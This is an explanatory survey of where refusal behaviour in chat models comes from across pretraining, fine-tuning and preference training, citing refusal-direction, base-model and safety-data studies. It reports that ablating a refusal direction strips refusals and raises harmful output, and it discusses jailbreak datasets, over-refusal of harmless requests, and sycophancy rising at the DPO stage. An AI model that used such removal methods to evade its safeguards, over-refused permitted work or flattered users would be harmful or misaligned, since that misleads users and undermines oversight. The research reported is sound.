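# Where refusal behavior comes from in language-model training pipelines

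## The training stages, and how the source of a refusal can be tested

A refusal is a response in which a chat model declines a request. For example, a model asked for help with a burglary will usually answer that it cannot help, often with an apology and sometimes with a reason. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the same models also over-refuse, meaning they turn down harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer.

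A chat model goes through several stages of training, and refusal could come from any of them. The text used in the first stage includes many examples of people declining things, and developers deliberately add refusals in later stages. A developer who wants fewer over-refusals, or refusals that are harder to get around, needs to know which stage to change.

Outsiders can study where a refusal comes from only if the developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions of the model, and few do. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that, as of November 20, 2024, none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a public ranking of chat models, had publicly available post-training data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from two open model families, Tülu and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

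### What the model sees at each stage

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining uses web pages, books and code. It reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. This loss does not distinguish good conduct from bad. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. All later training is called post-training, and a copy of the weights saved at any point is called a checkpoint.

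Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair each prompt $x$ with a response $y$ they would like to see, and train the model to reproduce it:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each response token given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but applied only to the response. If the data pair a harmful prompt with an apology and a refusal, the loss falls as those words become more likely after that prompt. SFT can make other responses more likely, but it cannot mark a response as bad.

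Preference optimization can. The model now sees two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The older method trains a separate reward model on such comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual form in open pipelines, works on the pairs themselves and skips the reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ the loss is

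$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the gap. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one, measured from where the model started. A refusal can stand on either side. Pairs that favor a refusal over harmful help push refusal up, and pairs that favor a useful answer over a needless refusal push it down. Knowing that a model went through DPO therefore says nothing about which way its refusals moved.

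In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model writes responses and a reward function scores them. Lambert and colleagues checked responses automatically, giving a constant reward to correct ones and no reward to the rest. A refusal to solve an equation gets no reward, so this stage could in principle make refusals less common even if it included no harmful prompts.

Tülu 3, for example, has refusal data in its SFT and DPO stages but none in its RL stage. Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and released a checkpoint after each stage. Of their 939,344 SFT prompts, 110,983 (about 12 percent) come from three datasets on safety and noncompliance. The same datasets supply 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts in the DPO pool (about 15 percent). Some of these prompts are harmless and only resemble ones the model should refuse. The RL stage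 uses only math problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

Refusals also pass from one stage to the next through the training data. In the related OLMo 2 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* describes, Ai2 sampled candidate responses from 20 outside models and from its own SFT checkpoints. GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for harmlessness, and the response with the best average became the chosen one. A refusal learned in SFT can thus reappear in a DPO pair as either the chosen or the rejected response, depending on the ratings.

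### Counting refusals

Experiments use a program to decide whether a response is a refusal, and the choice of program can change the result. The least compute-intensive programs search for stock phrases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of them. Other phrase-searching programs check only the opening words.

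The main alternative is a trained judge. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name, trained on about 87,000 labeled examples to decide separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The last two decisions are separate because a harm detector cannot tell over-refusal from a correct answer. In cases like the programmer's question, instructions for stopping a computer process and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless. On human-labeled responses, keyword matching reached an F1 score (a single figure that penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms) of 71.0, compared with 92.8 for WildGuard and 98.1 for GPT-4.

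*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the two methods of counting refusals disagreed on the same responses. The paper tests a way of steering LLaDA away from unsafe text. LLaDA is a text-diffusion model, which fills in a response over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. On 200 unsafe prompts, matching opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 93.7 percent without steering and 53.5 percent with it, while WildGuard gave 97.9 and 97.5 percent. Going by WildGuard's count, steering changed the wording of the refusals but hardly reduced their number.

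Phrase matching can undercount or overcount refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93 percent were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, most of them worded indirectly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people defending computer systems, phrase matching labeled more responses as refusals than human annotators did, and the two agreed on 80 percent of responses.

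Refusals that phrase matching misses matter most when comparing training stages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for fine-tuned models, citing an earlier check in which its results were close to human judgment, but notes that base models do not reliably produce the stock phrases. A base model that refused without them would score near zero, and SFT would then appear to have created refusal when it had only standardized the phrasing.

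Even with an accurate judge, the number of refusals counted depends on how refusal is defined. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) used a language model to label as a refusal any response in which the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then helps. The model's labels matched the human labels on 95.1 percent of 2,250 responses, close to the 97.9 percent agreement between two human annotators. A definition based on whether the user got the help would classify some of those responses differently.

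For that reason, many studies also report an unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge finds to give harmful help. The refusal rate and the unsafe rate need not add up to one, because some responses count toward both and others toward neither. Arditi and colleagues show a model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and instead explained why it is round, a response with no refusal phrase and no harm. Another response opened with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful help. Damaged models also produce a lot of nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor unsafe.

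XSTest is a standard test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, through double meanings, figures of speech or questions about historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Only the refusal rate on the safe prompts measures over-refusal, since the rate on the unsafe prompts measures ordinary refusal of harm. Overall accuracy counts both answers to safe prompts and refusals of unsafe ones as correct, so a rise between two checkpoints could come from either set. A model that refused everything would score 44 percent, and one that refused nothing would score 56 percent.

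### The refusal direction

Refusal also has a measurable trace inside the model. At every layer the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at one layer $l$ and one token position $i$ just before the response begins, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)}(\text{harmful}) - \mu_i^{(l)}(\text{harmless})$$

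This difference in means is a candidate refusal direction. It counts as a refusal direction only if changing the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Steering tests this by adding the vector to the activations, and ablation tests it by removing the part of the activations that lies along the vector. The team computed a candidate for each layer and position and kept the one that worked best in both tests while having little effect on how the model handled harmless prompts.

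"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports finding a direction in the models' activations that controls refusal in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions and increased unsafe responses. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too; one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Ablation left general abilities mostly intact, apart from a consistent drop on a truthfulness test. Most later work on the internals of refusal builds on this result.

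"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found the direction in 13 finished chat models, so the result does not show where in training refusal comes from. The paper classifies the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization. The direction appeared in both groups, so its presence does not point to either stage. Arditi and colleagues also left open what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and a base model could well have learned to tell harmful text from harmless text without ever declining a request.

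Later work has qualified the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of prompt, including requests too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering along any of them raised both refusal and over-refusal in much the same way. But ablating the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on prompts unrelated to safety. A refusal direction therefore depends on the prompts used to compute it, so two studies that use different prompts may not be measuring quite the same thing.

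### Three answers and what they predict

The simplest explanation for refusal is that the model learns it during SFT by imitating thousands of responses that decline. A second is that the model learns from preference or reward training that refusing is better than giving harmful help. A third is that the base model can already refuse when a prompt puts it in the role of an assistant, because its training data contains enough human refusals, and perhaps enough chatbot transcripts. Some base models do refuse before any chat training, which is evidence for the third explanation.

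Each makes a different prediction about what happens when a developer takes something away.

| If refusal comes from | SFT without refusal examples | No preference or RL stage | Pretraining text without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | Refusal mostly disappears, unless a later stage restores it | Little change | Little change |
| Preference or reward training | The final model still refuses | Refusal drops sharply | Little change |
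| The base model | Some refusal survives | Some refusal survives | Refusal weakens, or needs more examples to appear |

These answers are compatible. A base model might have a weak tendency to refuse that a few SFT examples bring out and DPO then sharpens. If a few dozen examples produce broad refusal, even on topics they don't cover, they probably activated an existing tendency, whereas if it takes tens of thousands, it is more accurate to say that SFT taught the model to refuse. Refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal may also have different sources.

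### What each kind of evidence can establish

Comparing released checkpoints is the easiest test, but it provides the weakest evidence of cause. It can show at which stage refusal appears, but not which part of that stage produced it. If the SFT checkpoint already refuses, for example, preference training is not necessary for refusal, whatever else it adds. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared five checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model and warned that they differ in objective, data and training history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage. Every checkpoint after the base model also refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, so a later stage could strengthen refusal considerably without changing the refusal rate.

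Transferring a direction between models ranks somewhat higher because it involves an intervention, but it tests a narrower claim. Suppose a researcher takes the refusal direction from a chat model and adds it to the activations of the corresponding base model. If the base model starts to refuse, it could already turn this direction into refusals, which supports the third answer. The result does not show that the base model would activate the direction on its own when given a harmful request, and that may be what post-training adds. The test also needs a comparison with random directions, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output.

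Removing data and training again gives direct evidence about what a dataset does. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a different behavior, sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, comparing checkpoints showed that the rate of sycophancy more than doubled at the DPO stage, but could not show which kind of DPO data contributed more. Training on separate parts of the data showed that pairs with a chosen response from a large model and a rejected response from a small one produced more sycophancy than pairs judged by GPT.

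Removing every refusal from the training data is difficult because refusals also occur in datasets without a safety label. The Tülu 3 SFT data include 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, from a collection that Ai2 cut by 5.4 percent because of overlap with its safety tests. Some of the remaining conversations very likely contain refusals. If a model still refuses after training without the safety datasets, the cause may be latent refusal or leftover examples, and researchers can tell which only by searching the remaining data. Dropping a dataset also makes the training set smaller and shifts its mix of topics, unless the experimenters replace it with something of equal size.

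Removing a whole training stage is a cruder test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six OLMo 3 models that were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. If their refusals differ from those of the standard models, the difference could come from either missing stage.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining with exactly one factor changed. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reports changing the loss by running more SFT on the chosen responses from its DPO data. Scores fell on every task, although DPO on the same data had raised them, so the gain depended on the contrast with the rejected responses. The same design would distinguish between the first two answers about refusal. Labunets instead changed the wording of the responses, keeping 40 harmless chemistry prompts fixed and varying only how the refusals to them began, then compared the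 resulting models at about the same refusal rate.

Even a clean experiment of this kind needs to be repeated. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes running Ai2's recipe, with 866,138 SFT examples and 378,301 DPO pairs, under different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data. The resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. A difference between a model trained with a dataset and one trained without it may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. Retraining a large model several times is expensive, so the best-controlled experiments on refusal tend to use small ones.

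## Base models that refuse before any chat training

A base model has learned only from pretraining text, so if it declines a harmful request, it must have learned to do so from that text. In 2024 four researchers tested whether base models refuse such requests. They compared three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion), with chat models that started from the same weights. For LLaMA 1 they used Vicuna, a version fine-tuned outside Meta.

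Each model responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of such requests. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 percent of the instructions on average, and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless instructions, so the base models' refusals depended on something in the harmful requests.

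The 48 percent may well be an undercount, since the researchers expected their phrase list to miss some base-model refusals. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each instruction has only one possible response. A model that gives an apology a slightly higher probability than an answer will apologize every time, and a small shift in the probabilities can turn a refusal into an answer.

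Refusal rates measured later on other base models vary widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports rates on 200 harmful requests made without any jailbreak. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5 percent of them in its base version and 100 percent in its chat version. Llama 3.1 8B went from 47.5 to 96 percent, and Ministral 3 8B from 29.5 to 85.5 percent. Chat training therefore added little to Qwen's refusal rate on this test but nearly tripled Ministral's.

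By contrast, the base checkpoint of the small OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied refused few of the 60 harmful prompts, even by WildGuard's count. Size alone does not explain this, because Qwen 1.5 has half as many parameters and does refuse.

### How the prompt format changes the refusal rate

A base model may follow a bare question with more questions, so researchers put the request inside a template, fixed text that labels one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. Chat models learn a particular template during post-training, but the experimenter has to choose one for a base model.

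The 2024 team handled the chat template differently for each base model. Qwen 1.5 worked well with its chat version's template, so they kept it. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with the official Gemma template, which labels the answering speaker "model". It began to give usable responses after they changed that label to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used only the speaker labels from Vicuna's template. They removed its opening sentence, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, because it would have given the base model instructions on how to behave.

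A follow-up check tested the effect of Vicuna's opening sentence on Pythia 12B, an open base model whose training text, the Pile, dates from 2020. When the prompt had only plain user and assistant labels, Pythia refused 13 percent of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. Restoring the sentence made it refuse all of them, with no change to the model itself. However, the check covered only harmful requests, and many of the new refusals were claims of being unable to help, so Pythia may have started to decline harmless requests too.

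A base model's refusal rate is therefore a property of the model and the template together. For a model $m$, a template $t$ and $N$ harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$R(m, t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[m \text{ refuses } t(x_i)\right]$$

where $t(x_i)$ is the request set inside the template and the bracket counts 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. In Pythia, changing only $t$ moved $R$ from 0.13 to 1. Other parts of the format can have a similar effect, and a base model whose response already starts with the words of a refusal tends to go on refusing.

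This makes rates from different experiments hard to compare. Some of the gap between 48 and 90 percent may also come from the format, since the chat models were prompted with templates from their training and two of the three base models with improvised ones. The team advised against reading much into the exact base-model rates.

Choosing a template by how well the model answers does not remove the problem. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes templates for the base versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5 that its researchers built "for the best output quality". This criterion is reasonable, because researchers can't learn much about refusal from a model that repeats the question. But good output here means output that reads like an assistant's reply, so a template chosen this way may also elicit an assistant's refusals.

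The template also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Arditi and colleagues, who found the refusal direction in chat models, state in an appendix that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Their base-model prompts contained only the instruction and a line break, with no speaker labels. That format gives a model little indication that a reply of any kind should come next. The 2024 experiments used prompts that call for a reply, so both accounts can be correct for the prompts they describe.

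### Moving the refusal direction into a base model

Another result in the same appendix points the other way. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the corresponding base models, and measured how closely the last-token activations aligned with that direction. Similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the representation exists before safety training and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

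The measurement shows that the base models distinguished the two kinds of instruction along this direction, but not that the direction was related to refusal.

The 2024 team also intervened on the base models. They first ran 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through the base and chat models of each family and computed a refusal direction from each model. They could then test two directions in every base model, its own and the one from its chat version.

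The steering test added one of two directions to a base model's activations at every token, at the layer the direction came from, and adjusted the strength. With steering, the base models refused more than 88 percent of the 100 harmful instructions. They also began to refuse harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Both directions worked, and the responses differed only slightly in wording.

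Simply disrupting the models would probably not produce recognizable refusals so consistently. The test does not show whether a base model's ordinary refusals depend on the same signal.

The team ablated each of the two directions separately while the base model responded to the harmful instructions. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing either direction made the refusals almost disappear. These two base models already used roughly the same mechanism as their chat versions, so chat training in these families seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent.

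The result was different for LLaMA 1, where steering raised the refusal rate but ablation hardly changed it. In Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's own refusal direction lowered the refusal rate, but ablating the direction found in base LLaMA 1 did not. Fine-tuning apparently gave Vicuna a way of refusing that the base model lacked.

The refusals also differed in style, with base LLaMA 1 tending toward short, blunt statements and Vicuna toward long moral explanations. When the team steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction on harmless requests, it often replied that it did not understand or could not do the task, which they called "incompetent refusals". The direction that produces these replies may mostly represent inability. If so, removing it would probably not stop the model from declining requests for other reasons.

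LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction. The ablation may have failed because the model's refusals depend on several directions, or because 32 pairs of prompts were too few to find the right one in such an erratic model, but testing one model isn't enough to tell which.

The OLMo models do not fit the Qwen and Gemma pattern neatly either. In Labunets's OLMo 2 experiment, removing the base checkpoint's own refusal direction changed almost nothing, although there were few refusals for ablation to remove. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and finished OLMo 3 models.

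### Chatbot transcripts in the training data

One explanation for these refusals is that base models imitate chatbot responses in their training data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its responses, including refusals, all over the web. Web text collected in 2023 for training base models would therefore have included examples of an AI assistant declining harmful requests. Google trained Gemma 2 and Alibaba trained Qwen 1.5 after ChatGPT's release, and many of these base models' refusals closely resemble a chat model's.

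The team included LLaMA 1 to test this. Its web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) dates the crawls to 2017 through 2020, before ChatGPT's release. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia, whose text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13 percent. A separate experiment found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose knowledge ends in September 2022. A base model can therefore refuse without training on chatbot transcripts.

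Leaked chat transcripts may still have changed how newer base models refuse. The two models released after ChatGPT used chat-like wording and shared a direction with their chat versions, while the one released before it did neither, as we would expect if the leak explanation were right. But the older model is also weaker and was trained with older methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the transcripts.

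Researchers do not appear to have published a count of assistant-style refusals in a typical web corpus. The closest available figure is for AI-written text in general. In 2026 Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl through an AI-writing detector. Among pages in the July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship.

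That figure is a poor guide to the number of refusals. A chatbot that writes an article has complied with a request, so the page usually contains no refusal. The crawl is also more than two years newer than Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, and AI-written pages were presumably rarer when those models' developers collected their data. A small number of transcripts could still have a large effect if few other texts show an assistant answering a harmful request, but without a count this is a guess.

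### Instruction data and filtering

A second possibility is that some of these models, unlike older base models, were pretrained partly on instruction data or text written by other models. Alibaba has said that it used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, and that Qwen2's pretraining, like that of previous Qwen models, included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Such data consist of tasks with good responses, much like SFT data. If the Qwen models that wrote the data had learned to refuse, some of their refusals could have entered the next model's pretraining data.

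Qwen's behavior is consistent with safety examples in its pretraining data. Before any chat training, Qwen 1.5 followed a chat template, which is odd for a model that has seen only web pages, and the newer Qwen3.5 refused nearly all harmful requests. Alibaba has not released the data, so outsiders cannot search it for refusals. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* also points to safety examples in pretraining, along with data filtering, as a likely reason for the refusals it measured.

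Experiments confirm that changing the pretraining data can make a base model safer. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared a standard base model with one pretrained on safety-oriented data, including synthetic dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that obtained harmful output, was 44 percent for the standard model and 11 percent for the safety-pretrained one. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding written reflections on safety to the pretraining text lowered the rate in base models from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, and a variant of the method lowered it to 1.01 percent. These rates measure harmful output, so they do not show how often the models refused instead.

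Filtering pretraining data could raise a model's refusal rate by removing helpful replies to harmful requests. Google says it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe text. Suppose a corpus contains 100 replies to harmful requests, of which 30 refuse and 70 help. If a filter removes 50 of the helpful replies, a model that learned these proportions would refuse 60 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. With greedy decoding the change would look larger, because the model's most common response would switch from helping to refusing.

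The arithmetic is only an illustration, and no one has run the matching experiment on Gemma 2. The critic who suggested filtering as the main cause withdrew that suggestion after reconsidering LLaMA 1, but still thought filtering was a plausible reason why newer base models refuse more fluently. *Safety Pretraining* cannot settle the question because its safer model differs from the baseline in several ways. A clean test would be to train two models on the same text, filtered for only one of them, and use the same template for both.

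### Human refusals and the assistant character

The best guess of one member of the 2024 team was that base models refuse so much because people were turning down requests on the web long before chatbots existed. Forum users replied to questions with "Sorry, I can't help with that", often because they did not know the answer. This explanation fits LLaMA 1 and Pythia well, since their refusals often cite a lack of knowledge or ability.

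The base models declined 3 percent of harmless instructions. If they had learned only to say "sorry, I don't know," they should have declined many more, because people often fail to answer harmless questions too. The models must have connected declining with harmful requests in particular, perhaps because the web also contains many people who refuse on principle, or perhaps because of how the template labels the respondent.

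The second idea is that a base model responds by predicting what a character would say. The template labels the next speaker as an assistant, so the model continues with what an assistant would probably say. Most assistants in books and articles are polite, helpful and law-abiding, so a refusal is a likely reply when a user asks for help with a crime. A refusal would be less likely if the template labeled the next speaker as a villain's henchman.

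Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model can already simulate a rudimentary version of this character with a suitable prompt, for example one containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. The prompt makes some continuations more probable without changing the model.

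Pythia's jump from 13 to 100 percent is expected under this account, because the added sentence did little except describe the assistant. Changing the label "model" to "assistant" for Gemma 2 may have had a similar effect, but the team also changed the punctuation and reported improved output, not a separate refusal rate. The obvious experiment is to vary only the name of the speaker who replies to a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. If a base model refused harmful requests as an assistant but helped with them as a henchman, that would be strong evidence for the character explanation.

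*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives more direct evidence that base models contain a suitable character. It describes a direction in chat models that separates their default assistant behavior from their behavior in other roles. The researchers computed this direction by subtracting the average activations across many role-play characters from the average activations in the default role. They then added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" 400 times at each steering strength.

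As the steering grew stronger, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other people in supportive jobs. Completions about personality mentioned traits like friendliness, kindness and helpfulness more often. The researchers concluded that the assistant in chat models comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and that post-training adds the idea of being an AI. A base model could therefore answer a harmful request as a conscientious professional would, even if its training data contained no chatbot transcripts.

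These completions were about jobs and traits, so they don't show whether the same direction makes a base model refuse. When the researchers steered chat models toward the assistant end of this direction during jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role, harmful responses became much less common, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still engaged with the request but redirected it toward something harmless. The inherited character may therefore explain harm avoidance better than it explains refusals that open with "I cannot".

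Marks and colleagues caution that features a model learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learned later. If so, studies of a model's internals would overstate how much post-training reuses characters learned in pretraining.

Whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B express a refusal depends partly on the character they are playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered both models toward a compliant character, and both refused less often. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97 to 2 percent, but more than half of its responses were then incoherent or otherwise degraded rather than clearly compliant.

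The refusal direction was almost unrelated to the assistant axis, with cosine similarities of -0.12 in Llama and -0.06 in Qwen. Acting as the assistant and refusing are largely separate in these two models, so a base model could have the assistant character and still need further training to refuse reliably. Zhong and Li tested no base models, however, and the two directions may be closer before chat training and then be separated by post-training.

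## Adding refusal examples to supervised fine-tuning

The most direct way to make a base model refuse is to include refusals in its SFT data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran what appears to be the first controlled test of how many refusals this takes.

The researchers used Meta's LLaMA at 7 and 13 billion parameters and Falcon 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, as base models. The general training data were 20,000 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. Alpaca has no dedicated safety data. The researchers added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to this data and trained a separate model for each amount. The amount of safety data was therefore almost the only difference between versions of the same base model.

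The safety prompts came from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers tried to get harmful responses out of a chatbot. The team picked 2,000 of the workers' questions at random and had GPT-3.5 turn each one into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5 also wrote the responses, which the team reviewed by hand. Most were refusals in ChatGPT's usual style, with an apology and the words "as an AI language model".

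The team measured harm mainly with a model trained to score responses from 0 (harmless) to 4, and checked the trend with OpenAI's moderation tool. They tested for over-refusal with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

| Safety examples added | Share of training set | Result for LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44 of 50 hand-checked responses to malicious instructions were unsafe |
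| 100 | 0.5% | Harm scores began to fall |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2.4 to 4.8% | Harm scores were substantially lower |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | Over-refusal on more than half of the 50 safe prompts |

The other two models followed a similar pattern. Safety data had little effect on general ability. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 percent on BoolQ, a reading test, with no safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000. The main drawback was over-refusal, which grew with the amount of safety data.

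The effect of the refusal examples depended on how the team phrased the training prompts. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the questions rewritten as instructions. This suggests that the examples, though few, did more than bring out an existing tendency to refuse, since in that case the phrasing should have made little difference.

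The model with no safety data was also inconsistent. It usually gave a safe response when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim.

In the 2024 experiments on base models, LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. After it was trained on Alpaca alone, at most 6 of its 50 hand-checked responses could have been clean refusals. The comparison is rough because the prompts, templates and measures differ, but it suggests that ordinary instruction data taught the model to comply, and that part of the safety examples' effect was to undo this.

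### What changed after 2023

These results are now mostly of historical interest. LLaMA 1 is a weak model by current standards, the experiments used at most 2,000 safety examples, and the tests included no jailbreaks. Later researchers used far more safety data and changed its content.

A 2024 study repeated the experiment on a larger scale with WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 150,000 general examples plus up to 60,000 from WildJailbreak. With no safety examples, the model produced harmful output for 69.2 percent of the standard requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The first 2,000 safety examples accounted for most of the improvement on these requests, cutting the rate to 6.9 percent. Using 60,000 cut it to 2.5 percent.

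Defending against jailbreaks took more data. With 2,000 examples, the success rate of a set of well-known jailbreak prompts fell from 74.7 percent to 33.7 percent. The team needed up to 60,000 examples before more than 95 percent of the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests combined were satisfactory.

The model's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts barely rose, from 7.2 percent with no safety examples to 7.6 percent with 2,000. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the same number of safety examples had caused over-refusal on more than half of the safe prompts. The most likely reason for the difference is that about half of the WildJailbreak sample consisted of harmless requests, many chosen to resemble harmful ones, with helpful responses. However, the 2,000 examples made up only 1.3 percent of this training set, compared with 9.1 percent of the earlier one, so the comparison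 does not isolate the effect of the harmless examples.

Other researchers kept the safety data small and changed the wording of the refusals. To reduce over-refusal, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trains the model to give its reasons before it refuses, using 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varies the structure of the safety responses for the same purpose.

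*Refuse without Refusal* also reports tests of released chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of the harmful requests, so a model can go through a developer's full chat training and still fail to refuse most of them.

### The safety data in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 SFT mixture, about 12 percent of which is safety and noncompliance data, shows how a more recent open recipe handles refusal.

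| Dataset | Prompts | Share of SFT prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% | Requests a model should not simply carry out, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones, plus harmless prompts for contrast |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 5.3% | Harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some in the form of a jailbreak |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 5.3% | Harmful and harmless prompts, both model-written and from people |

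CoCoNot covers reasons for declining that are unrelated to danger. A user may ask a question that nobody can answer, leave out necessary information, or treat the model as if it had a body and a personal life. Depending on the case, the right response is a refusal, a correction, or a request for details.

The share of refusals must be well below 12 percent. In the full WildJailbreak dataset, 49 percent of the prompts are harmless and have helpful responses. If Tülu 3's sample has the same proportions, about 25,000 of its 50,000 WildJailbreak examples are of this kind. For a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, WildJailbreak reuses the refusal written for the plain version. The model learns to give the same response to both, which it could not learn from plain requests alone.

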